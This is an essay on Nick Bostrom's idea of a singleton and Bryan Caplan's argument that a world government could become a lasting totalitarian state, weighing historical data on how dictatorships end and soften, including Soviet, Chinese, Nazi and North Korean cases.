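# Bostrom's Singleton and Caplan's Warning: Could a World Government Become a Permanent Totalitarian State?

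## What a singleton is, and what Bostrom says for and against it

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) and held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that one kind of singleton, a world government, might turn totalitarian and stay that way for a thousand years or more. Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2005) that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had asked him to write the chapter for a book they were editing, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter, he cites Bostrom's note and answers it in a footnote.

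### The basic terms

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. Bostrom gives the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power is harder to achieve. Governments everywhere tax people and draw boundaries, but none so far has been safe from every foreign army and every possible revolt.

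World government is an older and narrower idea than a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) uses the term for the idea of all humankind under one common political authority. Proposals for such an authority go back to antiquity and range from a single emperor to a federation of democracies.

Caplan identifies a totalitarian regime by its aim of turning ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. He argues that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist governments used far more brutality than they needed to stay in power because they had this aim. He derives from this aim the features that the historian Richard Pipes listed: an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the armed forces and the means of communication, and central command of the economy. For instance, the ideology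 has to displace rival values, and command of the economy makes citizens depend on the state for a living.

An authoritarian regime is a dictatorship without this ambition. Its rulers want to keep power but largely leave people's beliefs and habits alone. Caplan's example is China after Mao Zedong died in 1976. It remained a dictatorship, but Deng Xiaoping greatly reduced the role of ideology in daily life. Authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time, and Caplan asks whether totalitarian ones could too.

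### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's wide range of possible singletons includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine, provided that nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Two further examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who holds them, would form an "agency" in his broad sense. In the second, a moral code spreads that requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may become universal. It is then a singleton if it also prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

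These last cases stretch the definition, since it is hard to see how a set of shared values would allocate territory. Bostrom includes them because they have the one property he thinks all singletons share, the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If a machine were in charge, it might enforce only a few background conditions for security and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers.

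A world government is therefore only one type of singleton. According to Bostrom, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach, since it would not control them. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once, but only if they were too far apart to affect one another. By the same definition, a loose world federation whose members could leave at will would not be a singleton, because it could not put down an internal threat to its supremacy. Space colonies also matter to Caplan's argument, which depends on a totalitarian elite having no free society left to look at, because a free settlement on Mars would be within radio range.

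### Four problems for a world of separate powers

A coordination problem arises when agents each act for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Bostrom names four such problems that may be impossible to solve in a world with many independent powers at the top.

The most familiar example is the arms race. Suppose two states, A and B, can each arm or refrain. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each pair.

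| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B refrains from arming, state A gets 4 by arming and 3 by refraining. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by refraining. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both arm and get 1, although both would get 3 if they refrained. A mutual promise to refrain doesn't change this, because each state still gains by breaking it. An authority above them could change it by imposing a penalty of 2 on any state that arms. Arming would then yield 2 or −1, compared with 3 or 0 for refraining, so both states would refrain. Dante made a similar case for a universal monarch in the fourteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that when two equal rulers quarrel, someone with wider jurisdiction has to judge between them.

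Real states have more options than the table allows. They deal with each other year after year, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's, and they can agree to inspections. Whether this is enough depends on the weapon. If it can replicate itself, a single breach could be fatal, even if nearly every state keeps the treaty. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) pointed out that national bans on a destructive technology bring little safety if a few less scrupulous countries develop it anyway. A treaty that would benefit everyone can also fail in bargaining, because it may be impossible to buy off all the hold-outs.

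A race to colonise space has a similar structure. Bostrom relies on a model from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, colonists settle at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. If a colony launches *N* seeds and, on average, one in every *A* survives the journey, the colony leaves *G* = *N*/*A* successors at the front of the wave of colonisation, where empty oases are plentiful.

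Suppose that *G* is greater than 1 at the front. Some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept fewer successors, and still pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until *G* falls to 1. All the growth at each oasis then goes into keeping up, and a colony that launches a million seeds can expect just one of them to found another colony.

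Hanson's result assumes, among other things, that colonists have varied aims and enough independence to act on them. He also thinks property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and a singleton would face the same difficulty. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) regards this as a technical problem. A singleton could build a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws into every coloniser it sent out, and could postpone expansion until it knew how. This may work, but a tyrant could use the same method just as effectively.

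The third problem in Bostrom's note is extreme inequality. One state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead, through superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision), and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Unlike in an arms race, the winner would have no reason afterwards to want a different outcome. The contenders would have to strike any bargain earlier, while nobody knows who will win and each might prefer a secure share to a gamble. A contender who felt sure of winning would presumably refuse. Bostrom grants that the winner might itself form a singleton, but he thinks one that the world set up in advance could distribute the benefits more fairly.

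Bostrom's 2004 paper gives the fuller argument about the remaining problem, harmful evolution. He imagines "uploads", minds transferred from brains to computers, which can copy themselves almost instantly. Some hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because this is more productive, and those who keep their minds whole cannot compete. The result could be a rich and complex society with no conscious being in it. In a milder version, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom claims there is no strong reason either to think or to doubt that evolution would take such a course by default.

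Suppose one country wants to protect people who spend part of their lives on friendship, music and philosophy. It could tax the more efficient types and subsidise these people. But this lowers its productivity, and rivals without the policy outgrow it until it either drops the policy or collapses. A government that foresees this may cut the subsidy before any rival overtakes it. A singleton could keep the subsidy for as long as it liked, because it would have no rivals.

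### The price of having no rivals

The same lack of rivals makes a bad singleton so dangerous. States can go bad too, Bostrom writes, but when a singleton goes bad, so does a whole civilisation. A singleton, as he defines it, can prevent threats to its own supremacy, but its aims could change for the worse without threatening that supremacy.

A single state that fails has neighbours, and Bostrom names five ways in which they limit the damage:

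- Competing states may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system.
- Other states may invade or intervene.
- Part of the population may emigrate.
- Science and technology from abroad may filter in.
- More flourishing societies may serve as a model for reform or revolution.

These correctives are imperfect even now, since a dictator can close the borders and an invasion may kill more people than it frees. But in a bad singleton, none of them would work. Caplan puts the most weight on the example of better societies.

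As a remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. This would restore some of what it had lost, since people could move from a failing region to a better one, inventions could spread between regions, and voters or officials could see which policies worked. Such diversity would protect well against stagnation and the failure of one region, but much less against a failure at the top, because an agency that controls territory and can defeat any internal challenge can also abolish the diversity. The remedy's value therefore depends on the singleton staying good, or at least on the regions keeping some power that the centre cannot take back. If regions had that much power, however, the order might no longer be a singleton.

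His other two disadvantages are less dramatic. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, which would cause inefficiency. He says that whether this would outweigh the gains from coordination depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how severe the coordination problems are.

Creating a singleton could also do great harm, especially if one nation or group tried to do it by force while its opponents still had significant power. Rousseau raised a similar worry in 1756 about a federation of Europe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that only a revolution could establish it, and that it might do more harm in the moment than it would prevent for ages. Bostrom adds that in some situations, trying to stop a singleton from forming could be costly and risky too.

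### Why permanence makes the difference

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom had already listed bad world governments among the gravest dangers. He sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable if the victims can recover or cope, terminal if they cannot). An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

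Two entries on his list are political. In "misguided world government", a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and stops technological progress. If surveillance or mind control made its rule safe from insurrection, human life would go on but would never reach "posthumanity", his term for a stage of development beyond the human. In "repressive totalitarian global regime", humanity reaches that stage, but an intolerant world government, perhaps with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, allows only a small part of the good that such a world could contain. Bostrom judged scenarios of the first type much less likely overall than sudden extinction. He gave "substantial probability" to the group that includes the repressive regime.

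By contrast, Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable. It would be extremely horrible, and terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups, but humanity could eventually recover. His classification depends on how long the harm lasts, so even a mild government would be an existential catastrophe if it blocked all further progress forever. Caplan focuses instead on terror and mass killing, though both worry most about a regime that nobody can remove.

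Kant also feared a world tyranny, but he did not expect it to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a universal despotism would end in "the graveyard of freedom". But he also thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so the despotism would finally collapse into anarchy. Bostrom's scenarios require technology that removes this limit. If surveillance never becomes good enough to control a whole planet, a world dictatorship might still be as bad as the worst disasters of the twentieth century, but humanity could probably outlast it.

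The appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper presents a singleton as possibly the only escape from the evolutionary decline described above, and Bostrom did not conclude that humanity should avoid singletons. Two years later, he wrote that creating one would reduce certain risks but might increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. The hypothesis includes no date and covers every kind of singleton, from a world dictatorship to a shared moral code, so a reader could accept it and still think a totalitarian world state very unlikely.

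## How totalitarian regimes ended, and why Caplan thinks a world state could last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors soon softened the systems they had built. In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule was short-lived by nature or by accident. If by nature, it probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk at all. If by accident, future rulers could learn from these failures and last much longer. Caplan thinks most of the evidence points to accident, but he also thinks the regimes had one deep difficulty that they could not have escaped while free countries existed. His argument has seven steps:

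1. Popular revolt did not end the main totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed one, and new leaders changed the other two.
2. The new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to.
3. They were unwilling largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
4. A regime can hide those countries from its future leaders only by isolating itself, and isolation makes it stagnate.
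5. A stagnant regime eventually falls so far behind its rivals that they can remove it.
6. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to hide and no rivals to fall behind.
7. It could therefore last far longer than any totalitarian regime of the twentieth century.

The first three steps are historical claims that rest on very few cases. Caplan admits this and counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation because the events were so closely connected.

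### How the three regimes ended

Nazi Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only a crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. Caplan argues that Hitler would probably have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. He says Hitler's generals pressed for more caution, which he offers as an answer to the possible objection that the Nazi movement's own supporters pushed Hitler into war.

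The defeat may have been less accidental than this suggests. Caplan also argues that totalitarian regimes are prone to disastrous mistakes, because one man's quirks decide everything and his subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. His examples are Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler, who ensured his defeat by declaring war on the United States. If such mistakes are typical, a totalitarian state that exists alongside other states is always likely to start a war it cannot win, but a world government would have no foreign power to provoke.

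Germany also offers little evidence about how long a fully totalitarian system can last. According to Caplan, the Nazi state tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war, and it never had to replace its leader.

The Soviet Union became less totalitarian after Stalin died in 1953. Several leading Communists competed for his position, and Nikita Khrushchev won. He kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. Party members at home and abroad now heard from their own leadership that Stalin had been a tyrant, and Caplan thinks this demoralised them. Khrushchev's colleagues later removed him peacefully. They stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder or large-scale slave labour.

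As these men aged, the party found it harder to fill the top post with a reliable veteran of the Stalin years. In 1985 it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms snowballed, the Communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Caplan infers from this history that individual leaders matter a great deal. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, that radical changes came within weeks of Stalin's death, and that anyone who had proposed them earlier would have been shot. He thinks the Soviet record rules out the explanations many social scientists prefer, in which the person at the top makes little difference.

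Maoist China is the largest of the three cases, although historians have concentrated on Germany and Russia. Caplan cites estimates of 65 million civilian deaths under Mao, compared with about 20 million under the Soviets and 25 million under the Nazis. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced drive to collectivise farming and build up industry, caused a famine that killed 30 million of the 65 million.

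China changed the fastest. Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death. He privatised agriculture in practice, in a country that still lived mostly by farming, and gradually moved towards free markets under the name of "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Totalitarian rule can therefore end either because the regime falls or because, as in China, it survives but becomes authoritarian. A stable totalitarian regime has to avoid both.

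### Why the successors changed course

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can lose power. Outsiders may conquer it, it may govern so inefficiently that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group may arise, or the rulers may lose their self-confidence and willingness to govern. According to the novel, the rulers' own attitude is decisive in the end. Caplan quotes this passage, and his cases fit it well. Germany was conquered, while in the Soviet Union and China the leaders themselves began the change.

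Many people in the West believe instead that the Communist systems changed because they had proved unworkable. Caplan calls this "fundamentally incorrect". He argues that the systems were most stable when they performed worst. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He concludes that the regimes could have continued their totalitarian policies, but new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them.

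This is a good argument against the idea that hunger forced the rulers to reform. But it doesn't show that famine made the regimes stable, since the worst famines came under the leaders who used the most terror, and the terror may explain the stability. It also doesn't show that economic failure was irrelevant. A leader who is safe from revolt may still be ashamed of his country's poverty or worried about its army. On Caplan's own account, poor economic performance did matter, because the elite could compare it with other countries' performance.

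The succession problem is the difficulty of making sure that each new generation of leaders is as committed as the last. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the typical causes of totalitarian states' collapse. Caplan thinks the Communist parties could have tried much harder to solve the succession problem. The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet party, could have considered only hard-liners when choosing a leader in 1985. Mao could have killed every suspected "capitalist-roader", his term for party members who leaned towards capitalism, including Deng.

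Caplan grants that Khrushchev's break with Stalinism may have been impossible to foresee. This is a large exception, because even a party willing to kill everyone it suspects cannot act on doubts that a future leader hides or does not yet have.

### The isolation dilemma

Caplan thinks the most important reason successors lost their commitment was probably comparison with the outside world. Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but news of the difference in living standards leaked in. Senior officials were especially likely to see other countries for themselves, so the people with the most power to change the system also had the best evidence against it. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Caplan called the morale of this inner circle "the real problem" for totalitarian regimes.

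A regime could try to protect its future leaders by cutting off contact with other countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. Caplan expects this to work for a few generations. But totalitarian societies are already bad at inventing things, and if they also stop borrowing from abroad, they progress very slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed country and its neighbour start out equally rich, and that the neighbour grows by 2 per cent a year while the closed country does not grow at all. After 35 years the neighbour is twice as rich, after a century about seven times, and after two centuries more than fifty times. Eventually the neighbour can overthrow the closed regime at little risk to itself.

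Opening the borders would let the regime keep up, but it would also expose the next leaders to the comparison that undermined the last ones. A totalitarian regime therefore cannot preserve both its beliefs and its relative strength in the long run.

Many authoritarian regimes give their citizens a reasonable level of prosperity, so trips abroad demoralise their officials only mildly. These regimes can therefore allow enough contact with other countries to keep up with them. Caplan uses this to explain why authoritarian rule has lasted so much better than totalitarian rule.

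Nuclear weapons weaken the dilemma. If a poor, isolated state can destroy its enemies' cities, those enemies cannot overthrow it without serious risk, however rich they become. Caplan seems to accept this in a later interview, the Utilitarian Podcast's *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, where he suggests that North Korea's nuclear arsenal might give its dictatorship "near immortality". He also gives an 80 per cent chance that Kim Jong-un will rule until his death.

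If a nuclear arsenal protects a closed country permanently, a totalitarian regime doesn't need to rule the world to last. But one lifetime is too short to show that it does, and over several centuries the richer countries might develop a defence against the weapons. The people of such a state would also still have free countries to flee to or get help from, unlike people under a world government.

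### How a world state escapes the dilemma

With no free countries left, a totalitarian elite would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. The regime could no longer borrow foreign ideas, but it would not need them, since no rival could overtake it. None of the outside correctives Bostrom lists would remain.

Caplan goes further and argues that stagnation could make a world regime more stable. Its officials could simply avoid all change. Rulers who have to compete with other states must work out which changes threaten their power, which is much harder. Gorbachev presumably did not expect moderate reforms to end the Soviet Union.

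Even with no free countries left to observe, the first generation under a world regime would remember them, and their books and films would survive for much longer. The regime would have to destroy or discredit these records, much as the ruling party in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* constantly rewrites the past. The early decades would probably be the most dangerous for the regime, because each later generation would find it harder to imagine an alternative.

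A more serious gap in the argument is that the lack of an outside comparison removes only one reason for leaders to lose their commitment, and there may be others. Officials might want to end the terror because it threatens their own families, or they might prefer comfort to ideology. Caplan himself observes that the leaders of totalitarian movements shift over time from remaking human nature to keeping control. If this happens without any foreign influence, a world dictatorship might last very long and still become merely authoritarian. Caplan would consider that much less terrible, but it could still block humanity's progress in the way Bostrom fears.

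Caplan argues that if a world government became totalitarian, the pressures that limited earlier tyrannies would mostly be gone. But he told the Utilitarian Podcast that a world government "does not have to" become totalitarian.

The world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* comes close to the same result without a world government. Three totalitarian powers, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, control the Earth and fight each other endlessly. An official from Oceania who visited Eurasia would find the same poverty and misery as at home, so contact would not harm either regime. Each power has to keep up only with rivals that are also stagnant. Orwell adds that conquest from outside is no longer a real danger to any of them.

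Rivalry would even give such a world one advantage over a world state. In Orwell's account, which Caplan finds interesting, the three enemies prop one another up because the war keeps ideological fervour alive. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's 2005 preview of the chapter at Econlib, argued that a world government would deprive a would-be despot of the external enemy he needs as an excuse for extraordinary powers. But a world regime might invent enemies instead, and traitors at home would serve the purpose.

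Orwell's three-power arrangement could also break down if one power fell so far behind that another could easily conquer it, but that would only move the world closer to a single totalitarian government. Caplan sees secession as the greater danger to the system, because each new independent country might liberalise, and a single free country would be enough to make all the others look bad.

### Technologies that could solve the succession problem

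The telescreen in Orwell's novel is a two-way television through which the police can watch people at home. Caplan agrees that better surveillance would make it easier to find dissidents, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian rule last longer, because regimes without telescreens were already extremely stable as long as their leaders stayed committed. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party, who behaved like everyone else until they reached the top.

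Caplan was somewhat more worried in 2018, when Wiblin and Harris asked him about cheap cameras and China's plans to rank its citizens, partly by their loyalty. He guessed that such a ranking would be about 25 per cent worse than what totalitarian regimes already did, and a bigger step backwards for China, which had liberalised. He did not say that surveillance would solve the succession problem.

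Caplan is more concerned about technologies that reveal or change what people think. Brain scans might one day identify sceptics before they rise in the party, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Since political orientation is partly genetic, a regime could use genetic tests to keep people prone to critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction, breed loyal citizens and raise them in state institutions.

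These methods would not need to be accurate. A party might have 10,000 officials, 100 of them secret sceptics, and a test that catches 90 per cent of the sceptics but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the loyal officials. A decent government could never use this test, because it would condemn 990 loyal people in order to catch 90 sceptics, but a totalitarian party might not care. Purging everyone flagged would leave 10 sceptics among 8,920 officials, reducing their share from one in 100 to about one in 900.

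Even a perfect test would leave two difficulties. Officials would have to be tested repeatedly, because one who is loyal at forty may be a reformer at sixty. The leader would also have to be tested. If nobody can force the leader to take the test, a change of heart would go unnoticed at the top, where Caplan thinks the decisive changes happen. Genetic selection avoids part of this problem because it aims to produce people who would never become sceptics, but a genetic tendency predicts a person's opinions much less reliably than a scan that could read them.

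Extending the leader's life would be a more direct solution, since the regime would rarely or never need a successor. According to Caplan, Stalin had a research programme to make him immortal. Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that there is an 80 per cent chance Stalin would still rule the Soviet Union if the programme had worked.

Wiblin replied with an argument from the researcher Anders Sandberg that dictators often lose power before they die, so longer lives would extend their regimes only moderately. Caplan answered that this does not apply to the most extreme regimes. Among the totalitarian rulers he had mentioned, he could think of only one whose regime ended before he died, Pol Pot of Cambodia, and it ended because Vietnam invaded Cambodia, which had no nuclear weapons.

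His reply has some force, since a ruler who has killed every possible rival is safer than an ordinary dictator. But there have been only a handful of such rulers, and each held power for a few decades at most. A small yearly risk of a coup or an assassination could easily fail to show up in such a short record. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, a ruler who never aged would have only about a 37 per cent chance of staying in power for a century, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Life extension would therefore have to come with near-perfect security to produce the permanence that Caplan fears.

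Technology may also work against dictators. Some critics of Orwell point out that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance. Caplan accepts that technology's future effects are hard to predict, and he imagines that genetic screening might prevent the birth of another Stalin instead of a dissident. He still expects technology to make stable totalitarianism possible eventually.

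The result might be less violent than the regimes of the last century. If drugs or genetic engineering made people want to obey, their rulers would have little need for terror, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. But Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that a society whose members had been bred to like totalitarianism would still be a "terrible hellish dystopia".

### Caplan's advice

Caplan does not want to stop research on the brain, genetics or ageing. He thinks that blocking any technology people want to buy would be extremely difficult, and that the benefits of this research are enormous. He writes that it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of tyranny in a thousand years. He recommends letting individuals use the technologies freely and heavily scrutinising governments that use them.

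Critics of genetic engineering often warn of a slippery slope, and Caplan agrees that there is one for parents and another for governments. Parents allowed to screen for diseases will soon want to select for intelligence, and a government allowed to screen out violent temperaments will be tempted to screen out nonconformity. He expects parents' choices to lead to a healthier and smarter version of today's diverse world, because parents want different things for their children. But he thinks government control could produce a population docile enough to make totalitarianism stable.

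Parents might make less diverse choices than Caplan expects, especially if schools and employers all reward the same traits. Scrutiny can restrain a government that still answers to courts, journalists and voters, but a regime that has escaped them could seize whatever technology private firms had developed. His advice is therefore mainly a way to prevent totalitarian rule from starting.

The same is true of his political advice, which is to keep many independent governments in competition. He also gives two more familiar reasons for this advice, that people and capital can leave a bad government and that different policies can be compared. These reasons resemble Bostrom's case for diversity inside a singleton. Caplan does not want countries to close themselves off. He thinks xenophobia is a weak argument against world government, and that countries can get the large benefits of trade without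 a political union, since each can lower its own tariffs.

He also suggests that historians publicise the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao, which are less well known than Hitler's, and explain how political centralisation led to them. He was not confident that people would listen, and he was even less confident by 2018. He had concluded from his research on education that people rarely apply what they learn, and he told Wiblin and Harris that those who know history usually use it for their own purposes. He suggested that voters in a free country choose boring politicians with no new ideas.

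## How well the history and the probabilities hold up

Caplan's historical evidence comes from three regimes. Political scientists have collected data on several hundred dictatorships, most of them authoritarian rather than totalitarian. Their findings fit his view that a ruthless regime has little to fear from its subjects. But the findings also suggest that regimes soften for reasons that would still exist in a world state.

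### Revolts and coups

In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) gives theoretical support for his claim that no internal force would have removed Hitler, Stalin or Mao. He is replying to the economist Ludwig von Mises, who thought that even dictators must follow public opinion because an unhappy majority will overthrow them. Caplan's main objection, borrowed from the economist Gordon Tullock, is that one extra rebel hardly changes a revolt's chance of success (from 0.53278 to 0.53279 in Tullock's example) but runs a serious risk of injury or death. A dictator can therefore survive even if everyone wants him gone. Caplan adds that revolt is dangerous even when it is certain to win. If citizens expect a 10 per cent chance of dying in it, they will put up with any policy they think less bad than that risk. His historical example is Stalin's collectivisation of farming,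 which Stalin completed even though most Soviet citizens hated it.

Revolts succeed more often than this theory suggests. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 123 authoritarian regimes and their 181 leaders between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, the most common exit was death in office, at 31 per cent, but revolts ousted 24 per cent and coups another 10 per cent.

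However, few of these leaders ran anything like Stalin's state. When leaders died in office, the elite had generally agreed on using repression. Leaders who were forced out had often faced defections by senior officials, an opposition with some room to organise, or security forces that had lost influence. Totalitarian rulers work hard to prevent all three.

Regimes born of revolution are a closer comparison. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, listed 355 autocracies since 1900 and classed 20 as revolutionary, meaning that a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime and then tried to remake society by force. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that 71 per cent of the revolutionary ones lasted thirty years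 or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives the average lifespans from that study as nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 for the rest.

Levitsky and Way attribute the difference to what happens soon after the revolution. Radical policies provoke a civil war or a foreign attack. This sometimes destroys the regime, but one that survives usually has a united elite, a loyal army that it built itself, and no organised rivals left. Stalin could purge 90 per cent of his top officers in 1937–38 without facing a coup. After the German invasion of 1941, which he had refused to prepare for, a few Politburo members went uninvited to his country house. According to one account, he seemed to expect them to arrest him, but they left him in power.

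Eleven of the twenty regimes had ended by the time Levitsky and Way wrote. Military defeat destroyed four within their first few years, and their own armies overthrew two. The other five, including the Soviet Union, ended between 1990 and 2000. This record supports Caplan's view that such regimes are hard to remove from inside, but it omits his clearest case, Nazi Germany, which Levitsky and Way exclude because Hitler came to power through existing institutions.

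Their figures also measure how long a regime kept power, not how long it stayed totalitarian. They count China as one regime since 1949, although Caplan thinks it became merely authoritarian under Deng.

### The leaders' will and the economy

Caplan (2010) argued on Econlib that the Soviet Union collapsed because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He wrote that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, starting with active dissidents and eventually including anyone who had ever visited the West.

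Levitsky and Way also think willingness to use violence matters, but they find that it faded among people well below the top leaders. They cite an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze, which found that the Soviet state's use of large-scale force against protests dropped sharply in the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died off. By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders had difficulty getting the armed services to suppress protests, so a new Stalin would have needed officers who were willing to shoot protesters.

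In China, by contrast, veterans of the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s, were still alive in 1989. They helped unite the party behind the massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square. The Chinese regime was then 40 years old, while the Soviet regime was over 70.

Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule was short-lived by nature or by accident. If ruthlessness fades throughout a regime as its founders die, choosing a hard-liner instead of Gorbachev might only have delayed Soviet reform. A world state's founders would die too, and its ruthlessness might fade in the same way unless it found a technical way to prevent this.

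The evidence on economic failure is less favourable to Caplan than it once looked. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his co-authors had concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) pointed out in *New Data Set* that this study had treated consecutive dictatorships as one, so it recorded no change when a crisis brought down one dictatorship and another took its place. Among the 280 autocratic regimes they identified between 1946 and 2010, more than half of all breakdowns led to a new autocracy. The earlier result therefore shows only that crises did not make democracy more likely.

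Revolutionary regimes have survived terrible crises, as Cuba's did after it lost Soviet support. But Levitsky and Way argue that this resilience weakens with age. As the founders die and foreign threats recede, ambition and patronage replace ideology as the elite's main bond, and the regime's stability depends more on economic growth. This could explain why famines did not endanger Stalin while much milder problems preceded the Soviet collapse, a contrast Caplan relies on.

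In a review of Levitsky and Way's book, George Anderson writes that Gorbachev hoped his reforms would address deep political and economic weaknesses. On this account, economic failure gave him a reason to start reforms, and his unwillingness to use mass violence helps explain why he lost control. Caplan is probably right that the Soviet regime could have lasted longer under a more brutal leader, but he is too quick to dismiss the economy's role.

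### Why regimes soften

Most dictatorships survive the dictator's death. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left in other ways, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. The officials around a dying ruler have usually supported him for years, and they risk their own privileges if they fight over the succession.

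These figures don't contradict Caplan. The Soviet and Chinese regimes also survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but Caplan's succession problem is about whether the next leader keeps up the terror. In their later study, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader leaves, especially if he had ruled for twenty years or more. They give the change from Stalin to Khrushchev as an example. They suggest that the easing may partly be a return to normal, because repression usually increases towards the end of a long reign.

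Comparison with the outside world, which Caplan stresses, may well have mattered in the Soviet Union. But repression also eases in ordinary dictatorships, where officials may have had no grand ideology to lose faith in. If much of this easing has causes other than that comparison, a totalitarian world state would tend to become less repressive too.

Some evidence also supports Orwell's idea that foreign enemies strengthen a regime. Levitsky and Way argue that officials who fear foreign enemies will destroy the regime see even open dissent as treason, so elite unity faded more slowly in countries that faced decades of outside hostility, such as Cuba, Iran and Vietnam. Elite unity appears weaker in Eritrea and Rwanda, whose regimes began after the Cold War and faced smaller threats. Under a world government, there would be no foreign enemies and no free countries. Caplan's argument requires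 that losing the free countries would strengthen the regime more than losing the enemies would weaken it, and no existing case shows this.

### North Korea

North Korea is the best test of whether a totalitarian regime can manage succession with a much richer and freer country next door. Kim Il-sung ruled until he died in 1994, his son Kim Jong-il ruled until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong-un then took over. Neither successor became a reformer like Khrushchev or Deng, although Kim Jong-un reportedly attended school in Switzerland for a time. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives the dynasty's age as "76 years and counting", already longer than the 74 years of Soviet communism.

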